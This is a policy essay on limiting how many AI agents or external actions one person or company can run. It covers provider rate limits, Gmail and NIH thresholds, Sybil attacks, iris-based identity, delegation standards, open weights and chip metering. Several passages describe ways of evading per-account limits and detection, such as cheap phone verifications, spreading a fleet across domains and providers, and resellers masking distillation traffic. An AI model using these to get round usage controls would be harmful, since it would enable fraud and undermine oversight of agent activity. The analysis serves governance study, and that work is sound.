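A cloud provider that only rents out machines knows who pays for them, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and how much data goes in and out. It normally doesn't know what the software is doing. It can switch the machines off, but that also stops the customer's honest work.

Agents are also easy to overlook in a data centre. On the assumptions used earlier, a thousand copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters need 10^16 FLOP/s. Ten H100 chips could supply that at their full rated speed, or a hundred at a tenth of that speed. A rule that covered only customers with at least a thousand chips would miss these agents, while a threshold of ten chips would cover many universities and small companies. An operator who uses a model provider's service needs no AI chips of their own, because an ordinary server can run the software around the model.

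The most useful thing a cloud provider can contribute is the customer's verified identity. Banks must do similar checks, known as "know your customer". Ansari discusses a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that the US government require such checks from companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development. Training is an easier case than agents, because a few large customers book machines for long periods, while agents produce huge numbers of small requests, often from software that runs without supervision.

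A provider could check each customer's identity once, when the account opens, and then attribute every request to that account. The four companies in Ansari's study authenticate accounts but do not check identity as fully as a bank does. For example, Anthropic's privacy policy provides for collecting identity documents only in certain circumstances.

Ansari draws lessons from the rules against money laundering, which more than 200 jurisdictions have adopted over about thirty years. Banks can check customers on a very large scale, and regulators can adjust reporting thresholds as they learn. But criminals move money to places with weaker checks, so the rules depend on international cooperation. Limits on agents would need cooperation too, because buying computing power abroad is at least as easy as moving money there.

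Cloud companies can do much more when they sell access to models, because each request then passes through their systems. Ansari rates ten of the twenty mechanisms, including rate limiting, as primary tools for such a marketplace, compared with seven for a national regulator. A marketplace can also add its own controls to those of the model's developer. For example, Google checks images that customers send to Anthropic's models through its cloud for child abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's filters. It could also add a count of active copies.

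A regulator would need to specify which company is responsible for enforcing the limit. Amazon sets request limits for each model and region in its Bedrock service, but Anthropic sets the limits for the Claude Platform on Amazon's cloud. If a rule doesn't name the responsible company, each may assume that the other is enforcing the limit.

### Receiving services

A receiving service can count an agent's external actions no matter which model the agent uses, because it counts what arrives. A message from the newest model counts the same as one from an old model on someone's laptop, or one that a person typed. The service doesn't need access to the model, the chips or the operator's records.

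The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, uses a limit of this kind. It accepts no more than six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project (NIH, 2025). The limit took effect with the 25 September 2025 deadline and covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants.

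NIH introduced the limit because some investigators were submitting large numbers of applications, possibly with the help of AI, and straining the review process. It had evidence that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. Under the new limit, submitting 40 applications would take almost seven years. NIH expected the limit to affect relatively few people.

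Under the same notice, NIH won't treat applications as original if AI has substantially developed them. That rule is much harder to enforce, because software that detects AI writing makes mistakes. In its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, the University of California, San Francisco, asks its investigators to certify that their applications are their own work, but a dishonest applicant can sign anyway. Enforcing the limit of six requires only a list of names and dates, because a seventh application is over the limit even if a scientist wrote all of it.

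Unlike most receiving services, NIH knows who its applicants are. Gmail has to rely on internet domains to identify senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google adds up all messages from the same primary domain, so a company that sends 2,500 from its primary domain and 2,500 from a promotions subdomain counts as a bulk sender.

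The number determines when extra requirements apply and doesn't cap how many messages a sender can send. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require every sender to use at least one of two methods that let Gmail check whether a message really comes from the domain it names. Bulk senders must use both, publish a policy for messages that fail the check, and include a one-click way to unsubscribe in their marketing messages.

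Google tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1 percent and never to let it reach 0.3 percent. High rates make later messages more likely to go to spam folders. Once a domain becomes a bulk sender, it keeps that status permanently, so a sender can't escape the requirements by sending less later. In November 2025, Google began enforcing its rules more strictly, including by rejecting messages.

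Gmail's rule therefore combines a volume threshold with a measure of harm, which separates the insurer from a scammer who sends as many messages.

Receiving services are weak enforcers mainly because each can count only the messages it receives. If 50 services each allowed 1,000 messages a day, a principal could send 900 to each, or 45,000 in total, without exceeding any single limit. Services also have different incentives, since a mail service loses users if it lets spam through, but an online shop may welcome orders from any number of agents. A regulator would therefore have to require large services to count activity by principal and report high totals to a shared register. To protect privacy, the register could hold only the totals, without the messages or the recipients' names.

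### Evidence for each action instead of a count

A receiving service can also ask whether a particular action is justified. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposed in June that agents should be free to plan but have no power to carry out certain high-risk actions by themselves. For a prescription of a controlled drug, the process would go like this:

1. The agent tells a "governance hub" what it wants to do. The hub replies with a random identifier and a list of the evidence it needs.
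2. The agent collects digitally signed statements from independent sources, in this case a patient record system, a service that checks for drug interactions and a register of licences. Each statement contains the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse it for another prescription.
3. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. If the evidence is complete, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so.
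4. The hub records the decision in a log that reveals later changes.

This could prevent a single disastrous action, which a volume limit can't do well. But it doesn't limit the number of actions, so a thousand properly documented prescriptions would all pass. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could also split a harmful plan into steps that are each legitimate. Collecting evidence also takes time and money, which makes the method a poor fit for high-volume routine work like email and a better one for drug prescriptions.

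The two approaches could work together if one of the required statements came from a counter, certifying that a principal had taken fewer than, say, 1,000 external actions in the past 24 hours. If all the large receiving services used the same counter, a principal couldn't get around the limit by spreading actions among them. Salfeld-Nebgen doesn't propose this, and it would be difficult to run. The counter would have to add each action to the total as it gave permission. Otherwise, when the total stood at 999, a thousand copies of an agent could request permission at the same moment and all get it. The counter would also have to be fast and reliable, since a failure could stop legitimate traffic everywhere.

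### Checking the counts that companies report

A regulator who relies on companies' figures needs ways to check them. Ansari concludes that commercial tools for governing models in use are common, but versions an outsider can audit are rare.

Billing records are a good place to start. Model and cloud providers charge for usage, so they lose money if they record too little, and customers complain if they are billed for too much. But bills measure tokens or machine hours, which reveal little about agents' external actions.

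An auditor can also open test accounts, run agents at a known volume and check whether the company's report includes them. If a company randomly leaves one account in ten out of its figures, the chance that *n* test accounts all appear in the report is 0.9^*n*, which falls below 5 percent at 29 accounts. If the company omits only one account in a hundred, the auditor needs 299 for the same result. Test accounts won't reveal special treatment for a favoured customer, so the auditor should also examine the largest accounts directly.

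Comparing records from different companies is probably the strongest check. If an operator reports sending 5,000 messages a day but one mail service received 12,000 a day from it, the operator's figure is too low. A lower count from the mail service wouldn't prove the figure correct, because the operator may have sent other messages through other services.

Logs like those Salfeld-Nebgen describes make it hard to alter an old entry unnoticed, because each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of earlier ones. But they can't reveal an action the company never recorded. Secure areas of a chip could also prove which software did the counting. Ansari rates such proofs as near-term, because the hardware is on sale but none of the four companies offers them for model requests.

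Auditors also need to see the records before companies delete them. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. Google's standard service keeps prompts for 90 days if they were logged for abuse investigations. Most of that text would be gone by the time of an annual audit, so a rule should require companies to keep the daily totals longer, since these are much less sensitive than the text.

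### One fleet, three places to count

Suppose a fraudster runs 100 copies of an agent, each sending ten scam emails an hour. Together they send 24,000 a day, half of them to personal Gmail addresses. The limit for someone who hasn't registered is 1,000 external actions a day, as in the earlier example.

If each email takes three requests, the fleet makes 72,000 requests a day, or 50 a minute. That was Anthropic's lowest request limit in May 2026, so a model provider with the same limit would let the fleet send 24 times as many messages as the rule allows. A token limit might slow the fleet down. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed between 30,000 and 500,000 input tokens a minute, depending on the model, or between 600 and 10,000 per request at this rate. For an agent that rereads its earlier work, 600 tokens would be tight but 10,000 would be plenty. The provider is more likely to catch the fleet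 from the content of its emails.

The cloud provider sees one small server with a little traffic. It might notice if the fraudster tried to run a mail server, since several large cloud companies block or restrict direct outgoing mail by default. The fraudster can avoid that by using a commercial mailing service.

Gmail receives 500 of the messages an hour and classes the domain as a bulk sender after about ten hours. If 1 percent of recipients report the message as spam, Gmail gets 120 reports a day, more than three times the 36 needed to reach a rate of 0.3 percent. Gmail can then send the remaining messages to spam folders or reject them.

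Receiving services should therefore count the messages to enforce a limit on them. The model provider is better placed to shut the fleet down, because closing one account stops all 100 copies, while Gmail can only reject messages as they arrive. The cloud provider can help investigators find out who is behind the server.

All this assumes that the fraudster makes no effort to hide. The next table shows what changes if the same fleet spreads out.

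| | One account and one domain | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 50 requests a minute | 25 a minute at each of two providers |
| Cloud provider | One small server | One small server at each of two companies |
| Gmail | 12,000 messages a day from one domain | 4,000 a day from each of three domains |
| Total external actions | 24,000 a day | 24,000 a day |

Each domain now stays below Gmail's threshold, although Gmail's ordinary spam filters still apply. No company sees the full 24,000. But Gmail alone receives 12 times the daily limit, so it could enforce the limit without anyone else's records if it knew that one person owned all three domains.

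## Tracing copies to one accountable person

The fraudster with three domains is an example of the Sybil problem, in which one party poses as many to get more than one share of something, such as votes, free trials or a daily allowance of actions. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, credit the computer scientist John Douceur with introducing the idea in 2002. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch that different accounts belong to different people, a network can't, in general, stop one party from presenting itself as several.

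### The price of another account

The real limit on a principal depends on how many accounts that principal can afford:

effective limit = limit per account × (budget ÷ cost of an account)

A limit of ten copies per account does not limit the total number of copies if accounts are free. Many services therefore ask new users for a phone number and send it a code. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The last two columns show what $100 would buy under the earlier limit of 1,000 external actions a day.

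| Country of the phone number | Price of one verification | Accounts for $100 | Actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | 1,250 | 1,250,000 |
| UK | $0.10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| US | $0.26 | 384 | 384,000 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 30 | 30,000 |
| Japan | $4.93 | 20 | 20,000 |

The fraudster who needed 240 identities to send 240,000 messages a day would pay about $62 for them in the US. Japan and Australia are expensive because of SIM costs and rules requiring photo identification, so stricter checks do seem to raise the price. But on many platforms an account registered in one country works in another, and a buyer can simply choose a cheap one. (Not every code works. The Cambridge researchers succeeded with 21 percent of fake US Facebook accounts through one large vendor and more than 90 percent through another.)

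Price alone is unlikely to stop fraud. If one message in a thousand finds a victim who loses $100, an account that sends 10,000 messages in the ten days before the service closes it brings in $1,000. An account would have to cost more than that to make the fraud unprofitable, and no household would pay so much for an agent to send its invitations. Closing accounts faster helps more. With the token bucket from the lowest tier, an account that lasts an hour can send at most 160 messages, which bring in $16 on average, still about 60 times the American price of a verification.

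An account can also cost less than it appears to, because one phone number may verify several. Maleki and colleagues gave an example using 2013 and 2014 prices for Google accounts. A SIM card cost up to 42 cents and could verify at least five accounts. Each account also needed an email address and a solved CAPTCHA, which together cost about 0.6 cents. That comes to 42 ÷ 5 + 0.6 = 9 cents per account, while someone who bought a one-off code for a single account paid 14.6 cents. A defender who assumed one number per account would overestimate the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6, or 4.3 if SIM cards cost 14 cents.

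In the 42-cent example, raising the price of one-off codes by a cent would cost an honest newcomer a cent and the attacker nothing, because the attacker uses SIM cards. Allowing at most three accounts per number would remove the attacker's whole saving and cost a person with one account nothing extra. A volume limit could go further by making all accounts on a phone number share 1,000 actions. But one SIM card works on hundreds of platforms, according to the Cambridge researcher Anton Dek. Each platform would grant its own allowance unless they shared a count.

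### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

When extra identities are free, one person can run many agents, as happened on Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 where AI agents could post, comment and vote. The site soon advertised 1.5 million agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, describes a configuration mistake that left the site's entire database open. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents.

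Moltbook had no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, so a short program could create millions. It also had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script. The Wiz researcher Gal Nagli said on X that a single agent had registered 500,000 accounts as a demonstration. If the 1.5 million registered agents included all of those accounts, one person controlled a third of the network, and the other owners averaged about 59 agents each. The figure of 17,000 owners may be too high, since it counts owner records and one person could have had several.

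A limit of 1,000 actions a day per agent would have allowed the average Moltbook owner 88,000 actions a day and Nagli 500 million. Fake identities also distort anything that depends on counting agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses three identities to report good experiences with a fourth, which then looks trustworthy to everyone else.

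### Accounts that each look ordinary

Moltbook barely tried to prevent this, but large organisations also got around the controls at Anthropic, which does try. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, they did this to train their own models on Claude's answers.

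That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account over the whole campaign. A customer on Anthropic's lowest limit, 50 requests a minute, could make that many in 14 minutes. Some accounts were surely much busier than others, but a per-account limit would have had to be extremely tight to make a difference.

The companies bought access through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. That reseller mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests to make the copying harder to spot. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. At 50 requests a minute each, 20,000 accounts could make a million requests a minute.

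Anthropic caught the campaigns partly by looking for what the accounts had in common, such as payment methods, synchronised timing and repetitive prompts. Maleki and colleagues point out that sharing resources across fake identities makes them cheaper but can also help defenders link them. An attacker who wants 20,000 accounts with nothing in common has to pay for separate cards, addresses and phone numbers. But detection was slow. MiniMax's campaign reached more than 13 million exchanges, even though Anthropic noticed it while it was still running.

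This is Anthropic's account of its competitors, and the company uses it to argue for export controls on chips. Anthropic can count exchanges on its own service directly, but outsiders can't easily check who was behind them. For a volume limit, who they were matters less than how many accounts they managed to keep open.

### Tying many agents to one person

If accounts are too cheap to count, a service could count people instead. World, an identity project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, released a test version of a tool for this, called AgentKit, in March 2026. The process, as described by Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, and in Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, from a search service for agents, works like this:

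1. A person visits an Orb, World's iris scanner, which checks that the same person hasn't registered before.
2. The person links a digital wallet to that identity in a public register called AgentBook.
3. When an agent contacts a participating site, the site replies with a challenge, and the agent signs it with the wallet's secret key.
4. The site checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook. It gets back an anonymous identifier that stands for one person.
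5. The site checks how much of the allowance that person has used. All of the person's agents share one count.

Exa gives each person 100 free searches a month this way. After that the agent pays, so Exa limits only the free searches. In a sale of 500 hats, World limited each person to one. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reports that agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders, and that creating extra agents didn't let anyone buy a second hat. The sale shows that the count works when people follow the rules, but it is a weak test of whether the count would stop a criminal, because few people would go to much trouble for another hat.

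*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that proof of personhood doesn't transfer to AI agents, because an agent has no body to scan and costs almost nothing to duplicate. It suggests telling agents apart some other way, perhaps by fingerprinting the model or making operators put down a deposit. This is true of agents, but a volume limit doesn't require each agent to be unique. It only requires a way to count each action against the right principal, which AgentKit addresses. Fingerprints wouldn't, because the insurer's thousand copies all run on the same model.

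AgentKit proves that somebody who once passed the iris check registered the wallet, but not that this person is giving the instructions or even knows about them. It also doesn't reveal who the person is, so a fraud victim can't use it to find somebody to sue, though a site can still block the anonymous identifier. AgentKit therefore helps a service enforce a limit on each person but doesn't make anybody answerable for harm done within that limit. A bank-style identity check is better at making people answerable, but it is less private.

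### Rented and stolen identities

Anyone who gets hold of a wallet's secret key can use its owner's allowance, and the owner may find out only when a site blocks them. People can also rent out their identities. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a Chinese-language site that sells TikTok accounts in bulk, including some advertised as having passed China's real-name registration. If sellers can deliver these, a check against government records doesn't stop someone from using another person's identity.

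If people would lend a verified identity for $20 a month, a scammer could rent 240 of them for $4,800 a month. Using each identity to take $100 from one victim a day would bring in $720,000 a month from 7,200 victims, far more than the rent.

Borrowing verified identities would still be harder than buying phone codes, because a vendor can keep buying SIM cards but each person has only one verified identity to lend. A ban is also more serious, because the lender can't get new irises and sign up again. This discourages lending, but it could be cruel to someone whose key was stolen. A fair scheme would need an appeals process and a way to replace a stolen key without creating a second allowance.

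### The case for and against scanning people

World's defenders argue that there is no good substitute. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer says reasoning about accountability among agents becomes extremely difficult without a solid way to prove that a human is involved. The engineer works for World, but Moltbook's records support the point, since it had 17,000 owner records and no reliable way to tell how many people they represented. World also says its cryptography lets people prove they are unique without sharing personal information. If so, the sites they visit would get less information than they would from a passport scan or a credit card.

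Critics object to the iris scanning itself. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* lists suspensions and investigations in Kenya, Spain, Portugal, Hong Kong and South Korea. Kenya's High Court ruled in 2025 that World had collected biometric data there illegally, and Spain ordered it to delete the iris scans collected there. Critics argue more broadly that a worldwide identity system built on irises creates risks that cryptography can't remove, because people can't change their irises after a leak.

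Exclusion is a more immediate problem. World reported nearly 18 million verified people when it released AgentKit, or about one person in 450 worldwide. A service that accepted agents only from them would turn away nearly everyone. Some of the rest live far from an Orb, and others have religious, medical or political reasons not to use one. The critics are therefore right that no law should make World's scan the only way to use an agent. But the exclusion objection is weaker if people can choose among several kinds of proof.

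### Permission that can only shrink

Even when a service knows that a person is behind an agent, it may not know what that person allowed. Several engineers have drafted standards to address this problem at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical protocols. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks an assistant to arrange a car rental. The assistant passes the task to another company's booking agent, and that agent contacts the rental firm. The firm then gets a request from software two steps removed from the customer.

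Under Hassan's draft, the request would carry a chain of signed permissions. The first would come from the customer, and each later one could only keep or narrow the permission before it. If the customer allowed the assistant to book and pay, the assistant could let the booking agent book but not pay. The rental firm would check every permission in the chain, because the last one could look fine even if an earlier agent had given itself more power.

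The chain can also carry a "write budget", which limits how many changes the rental firm will accept under the customer's original permission. The firm identifies the chain by the customer's signature, so hiring more agents doesn't create a new budget. If the budget is 20 and the assistant hires ten booking agents, they can make 20 changes in total.

The budget has several gaps as a limit on principals:

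- Each service keeps its own count, so 50 services would allow 50 budgets. Hassan acknowledges this and leaves it unsolved.
- The count belongs to one original permission. A customer who signs a second one would start a second budget, unless the service has another way to link the two.
- Services may misclassify requests. In Hassan's survey of telecoms interfaces, 57 of the 138 operations of a type that counts as a change by default had names suggesting that they only read data.

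The draft lets a service demand evidence about the customer, such as a mobile operator's signed statement that a phone line is at least two years old. That condition would exclude a fraudster with new SIM cards, but also a recent immigrant or a teenager with a first phone. A passport chip is another option, but it limits people to one identity per passport, and some people have two. Hassan says conditions like the age of a phone line make new identities more expensive but don't prove that a unique human holds them.

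The draft is one independent author's work, with a trial program that nobody outside has reviewed. To protect privacy, Hassan requires an agent to use a different identifier at each service, so that services can't combine their records. But limiting a person's total actions requires services to combine those records, and any such standard has to settle this conflict.

Blind signatures, an old cryptographic technique, could partly reconcile limits on agents with privacy. A trusted issuer could give each person 1,000 digital tickets a day, signed so that the issuer couldn't recognise them later or see where they were used. Every external action would use up one ticket. Services would check that the ticket was valid and not on a shared list of used tickets, without learning whose it was. However, people could sell their tickets, and investigators couldn't trace the buyer from the ticket alone.

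### A federal registry of agents

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would involve the government through a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) registry of "trusted, secure AI agents" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), gives more detail about the registry, though the version introduced in July may differ.

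Under the draft, both people who run their own agents and companies that offer agents to others would have to register. Only platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to admit registered agents. The FTC could accept a provider's own statement that it meets the rules, and would have up to 180 days to evaluate it.

The registry would therefore show who supplies an agent, but not who uses it or how many copies are running. A provider with a million customers would need only one registration. Each customer could appoint "1 or more" agents, with no maximum. The FTC would write rules for verifying that a request is made on a user's behalf, but the draft doesn't require a platform to check whether two of its users are the same person.

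The draft lets platforms set reasonable thresholds for how often and how much agents use their systems, and charge fees or limit use above them. These have to be in proportion to the platform's own costs and risks, and a provider can ask the FTC to review them. A shop could probably justify a limit that protects its servers, but it might struggle to justify one that protects other companies from the same agents.

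In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) doubts that the technology is ready, because the bill relies on trustworthy records of what agents did and why, which developers can't yet provide. When many agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to the agent responsible. Goodman thinks a law can push the technology forward if the government has the capacity, but worries that the FTC has become less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners. The FTC's independence matters for a registry because whoever controls the registry can decide which companies' agents reach the largest platforms.

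### Counting companies

None of this settles how to count the insurer, which is a company and can't have its irises scanned. With AgentKit, an employee would have to register a wallet for it, and the thousand claims agents would share that employee's allowance with any agents the employee runs at home. Pooling staff allowances would be worse, because the insurer would have a strong reason to pressure employees into having their eyes scanned. At 1,000 actions a day each, it would need 720 employees to cover its 720,000 daily actions.

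It makes more sense to treat a company as a principal. Hassan's draft allows this, since the first permission in a chain can come from an organisation. But people can then create new principals by setting up companies. If a company costs $100 to set up, 240 of them cost $24,000, almost 400 times as much as 240 American phone verifications. The fraudster who takes $100 from each of 240 victims a day would earn that back in one day.

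A regulator could close most of this gap by treating all companies under common control as one. Until a new company registered, its agents' actions would count towards the allowance of the person who controls it. The insurer and its subsidiaries would count as one principal. This requires reliable ownership records, and a fraudster can still pay a stranger to pose as the owner, which is a form of the rental problem.

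### More proof for more volume

A rule could require stronger proof of identity as the allowance grows. An account with only a phone number might get ten external actions a day, while an allowance of 1,000 would require proof that the principal is a unique person, and anything higher would require a legal name. A fraudster who wanted 240,000 actions a day would then need 24,000 phone-verified accounts. Those would cost an affordable $6,240 at the American price, but keeping them from looking connected is much harder than buying them.

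The burden would fall on honest people who can't or won't prove that they are unique. Their agents would need eight days to send 80 wedding invitations. Accepting several kinds of proof, such as a bank's identity check, a government credential or an iris scan, would leave fewer people in that position. If the providers can't compare records, someone with all three could claim three allowances, or 3,000 actions a day, but that is far fewer than the 384,000 that $100 buys with phone codes.

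## What open weights do to a volume limit

An identity check works only if the principal has to go through a company that performs it. When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the model's parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them without an account with a model provider. No provider then knows how many copies are running or who runs them, and no provider can stop a user by closing an account.

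### A limit the user can delete

If a developer published the weights with a program that starts at most ten copies, a user could remove that limit or run the weights with a different program. Training the model to refuse to work in large groups wouldn't help much either, because a copy can't detect how many others are running and further training can remove the refusal.

Ansari explains that retraining a model removes behaviour trained into its weights. Checks in the surrounding software remain unless the person retraining the model also controls that software. Account limits and suspensions remain if that person still depends on someone else's platform. A fraudster who runs a downloaded model on a machine at home controls both the weights and the software, and needs no platform. Ansari concludes that no shared monitoring exists in that case, and that regulators have to rely on controls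 on the hardware.

Many people use open models through hosting companies because good hardware is expensive. A host can count requests and check identities like any other provider, so a volume limit could still cover its customers. It wouldn't cover people who buy their own machines, including any who do so to avoid being counted.

### How far behind the open models are

Open models are capable enough to affect how well a volume limit works. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the same programming and agent tasks as the leading closed models.

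By early December, the best open model was about three months behind closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of ability. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be wider.

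The gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because public test questions end up in training data. On hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model was GLM 5.3. If the six-to-seven-month gap holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network by summer 2027.

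### How many copies fit on 16 chips

A person with a downloaded model still needs chips to run it, and chips can do only so much arithmetic. Take 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do about 10^15 FLOP/s. Suppose they spend a quarter of that on useful work:

16 × 10^15 × 0.25 = 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s

One copy of a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 10^13 FLOP/s to write 50 tokens a second. The 16 chips can therefore run about 400 copies, or about 4,000 copies of a model a tenth the size.

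Figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its own service in early 2025 give a rough check on the formula. A server with eight H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed, generated about 14,800 tokens a second. Two of these servers would generate 29,600, enough for about 590 copies at 50 tokens a second. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's, the formula gives about 1,080 copies. The measured figure is 55 percent of that, and applying the same ratio to the larger model would lower its estimate from 400 copies to about 220.

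Even 220 may be too high for a small cluster. DeepSeek made its servers this efficient by spreading its model over many of them, and it used other servers to read the users' text. Each user also got only about 20 tokens a second.

Memory can be a tighter limit than arithmetic. The 16 chips have 1,280 GB between them, and all the weights have to fit, including those that are inactive for a given token. The label for Ergo in Raschka's model gallery indicates 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. At one byte per parameter the weights take up 1,100 GB, leaving 180 GB for the copies' working memories. If each copy needs 2 GB, only 90 fit, although the chips could do the arithmetic for about 730. Storing each parameter in half a byte, at some cost in quality, makes room for 365. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1,400 GB even then and wouldn't fit at all. (Its owner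 could keep part of it in ordinary memory, but it would run far more slowly.)

So a few hundred copies is a reasonable estimate for a large model. That limits most of the harms a volume limit is meant to reduce, but only loosely. At 30 external actions an hour, 400 copies take 288,000 actions a day, which is 288 times the allowance of an unregistered principal in the three-tier illustration. If those actions were scam messages that all arrived, and one in a thousand took $100 from a victim, the operator would recover the price of the chips in 17 days.

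Plain spam needs even less computation. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second and takes 30 actions an hour uses 6,000 tokens per action, mostly for planning and checking. A 200-token message that needs no planning uses a thirtieth of that. The cluster writes about 20,000 tokens a second in total, so it could produce 8.6 million of these messages a day.

Like any limit on computation, this bound loosens as models improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If the computation needed to run one fell just as fast, the numbers would change like this:

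| Years from now | Copies on 16 H100s | H100s needed for 400 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 16 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 10,800 | 0.6 |

Small models already fit on home computers. A graphics card a tenth as fast as an H100 could do the arithmetic for about 25 copies of a model with 10 billion active parameters, and those could take 18,000 external actions a day.

### Putting the limit in the chip

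If software limits are easy to delete, a regulator might want to build limits into the hardware instead. Aguirre describes several ways to do this, three of which are relevant to limiting volume.

Metered inference would give a chip a fixed allowance, after which its owner would need new permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides such a system into licences, meters and throttling. It could work as follows:

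1. A licensing authority issues a digital licence with a budget and an expiry date, and signs it with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key in memory that nobody can alter.
3. A meter on the chip subtracts the work done from the budget. It could count arithmetic operations, clock cycles, energy or data sent to other chips.
4. When the budget runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it gets a new licence.

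*Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a design in which the authority decides on licences slowly and online, while the chip enforces them offline each time the model runs. The hardware also has a maximum that no licence can exceed.

A day's work for the 400 copies takes about 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP. If the licence allowed a tenth of that, the owner could run 40 copies all day or all 400 for 2.4 hours. The agents would take 28,800 external actions either way, but the 400 copies would finish before anyone had much time to react.

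A speed limit would prevent such a burst. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes a chip that normally runs at full speed and slows down by degrees when necessary. This is more flexible than switching it off.

A list of permitted connections would let each chip exchange data only with certain others, which would cap the size of a cluster. This could stop someone from training a very large model, but it would do little to limit the number of agents. Separate clusters of 16 chips can each run 400 copies of a model, and the copies can coordinate through ordinary messages, as the agents did before the Hugging Face intrusion.

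All three limits also share a weakness, because a chip can measure how much computation it does but not whether that computation serves a scam or a weather forecast. A budget small enough to limit a fraudster to ten copies would limit a university laboratory to the same amount of computation, unless the laboratory could get a bigger licence.

### What chipmakers sell today

Parts of these proposals already exist. Aguirre points out that Apple can lock a stolen device remotely, and that Intel and IBM sell processors with capacity that customers can unlock later. Many current AI chips also track the quantities a meter would need.

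| Proposal | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Metered inference | Usage counters, paid unlocking of processor features | A licence that halts AI work when the budget runs out |
| Speed limit | Chips with permanently reduced performance, for export | A limit that a regulator can change after the sale |
| Connection list | Network settings that the operator controls | A list that the operator can't change |

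Aguirre argues that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, but *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* describes the enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build. Both could be right, since a first version might work for companies that don't want to cheat. But the people who matter most here own the chip, can take it apart and have a financial reason to do so. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also says that chipmakers would probably add such licensing only if a law or treaty required it.

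The closest proposal in American politics is the Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in November for its annual defence bill. The act concerns the location of chips and aims to stop smuggling to China. One way to locate a chip is to have it answer a signal from a station whose position is known. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the station gets a reply within a millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres.

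The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. The text of a House committee's version quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) applies to chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. It would help a government find chips abroad but wouldn't limit what those chips do.

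### A draft treaty on chip clusters

The most detailed plan for tracking small clusters comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building superintelligence. Their full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers any group of connected AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s.

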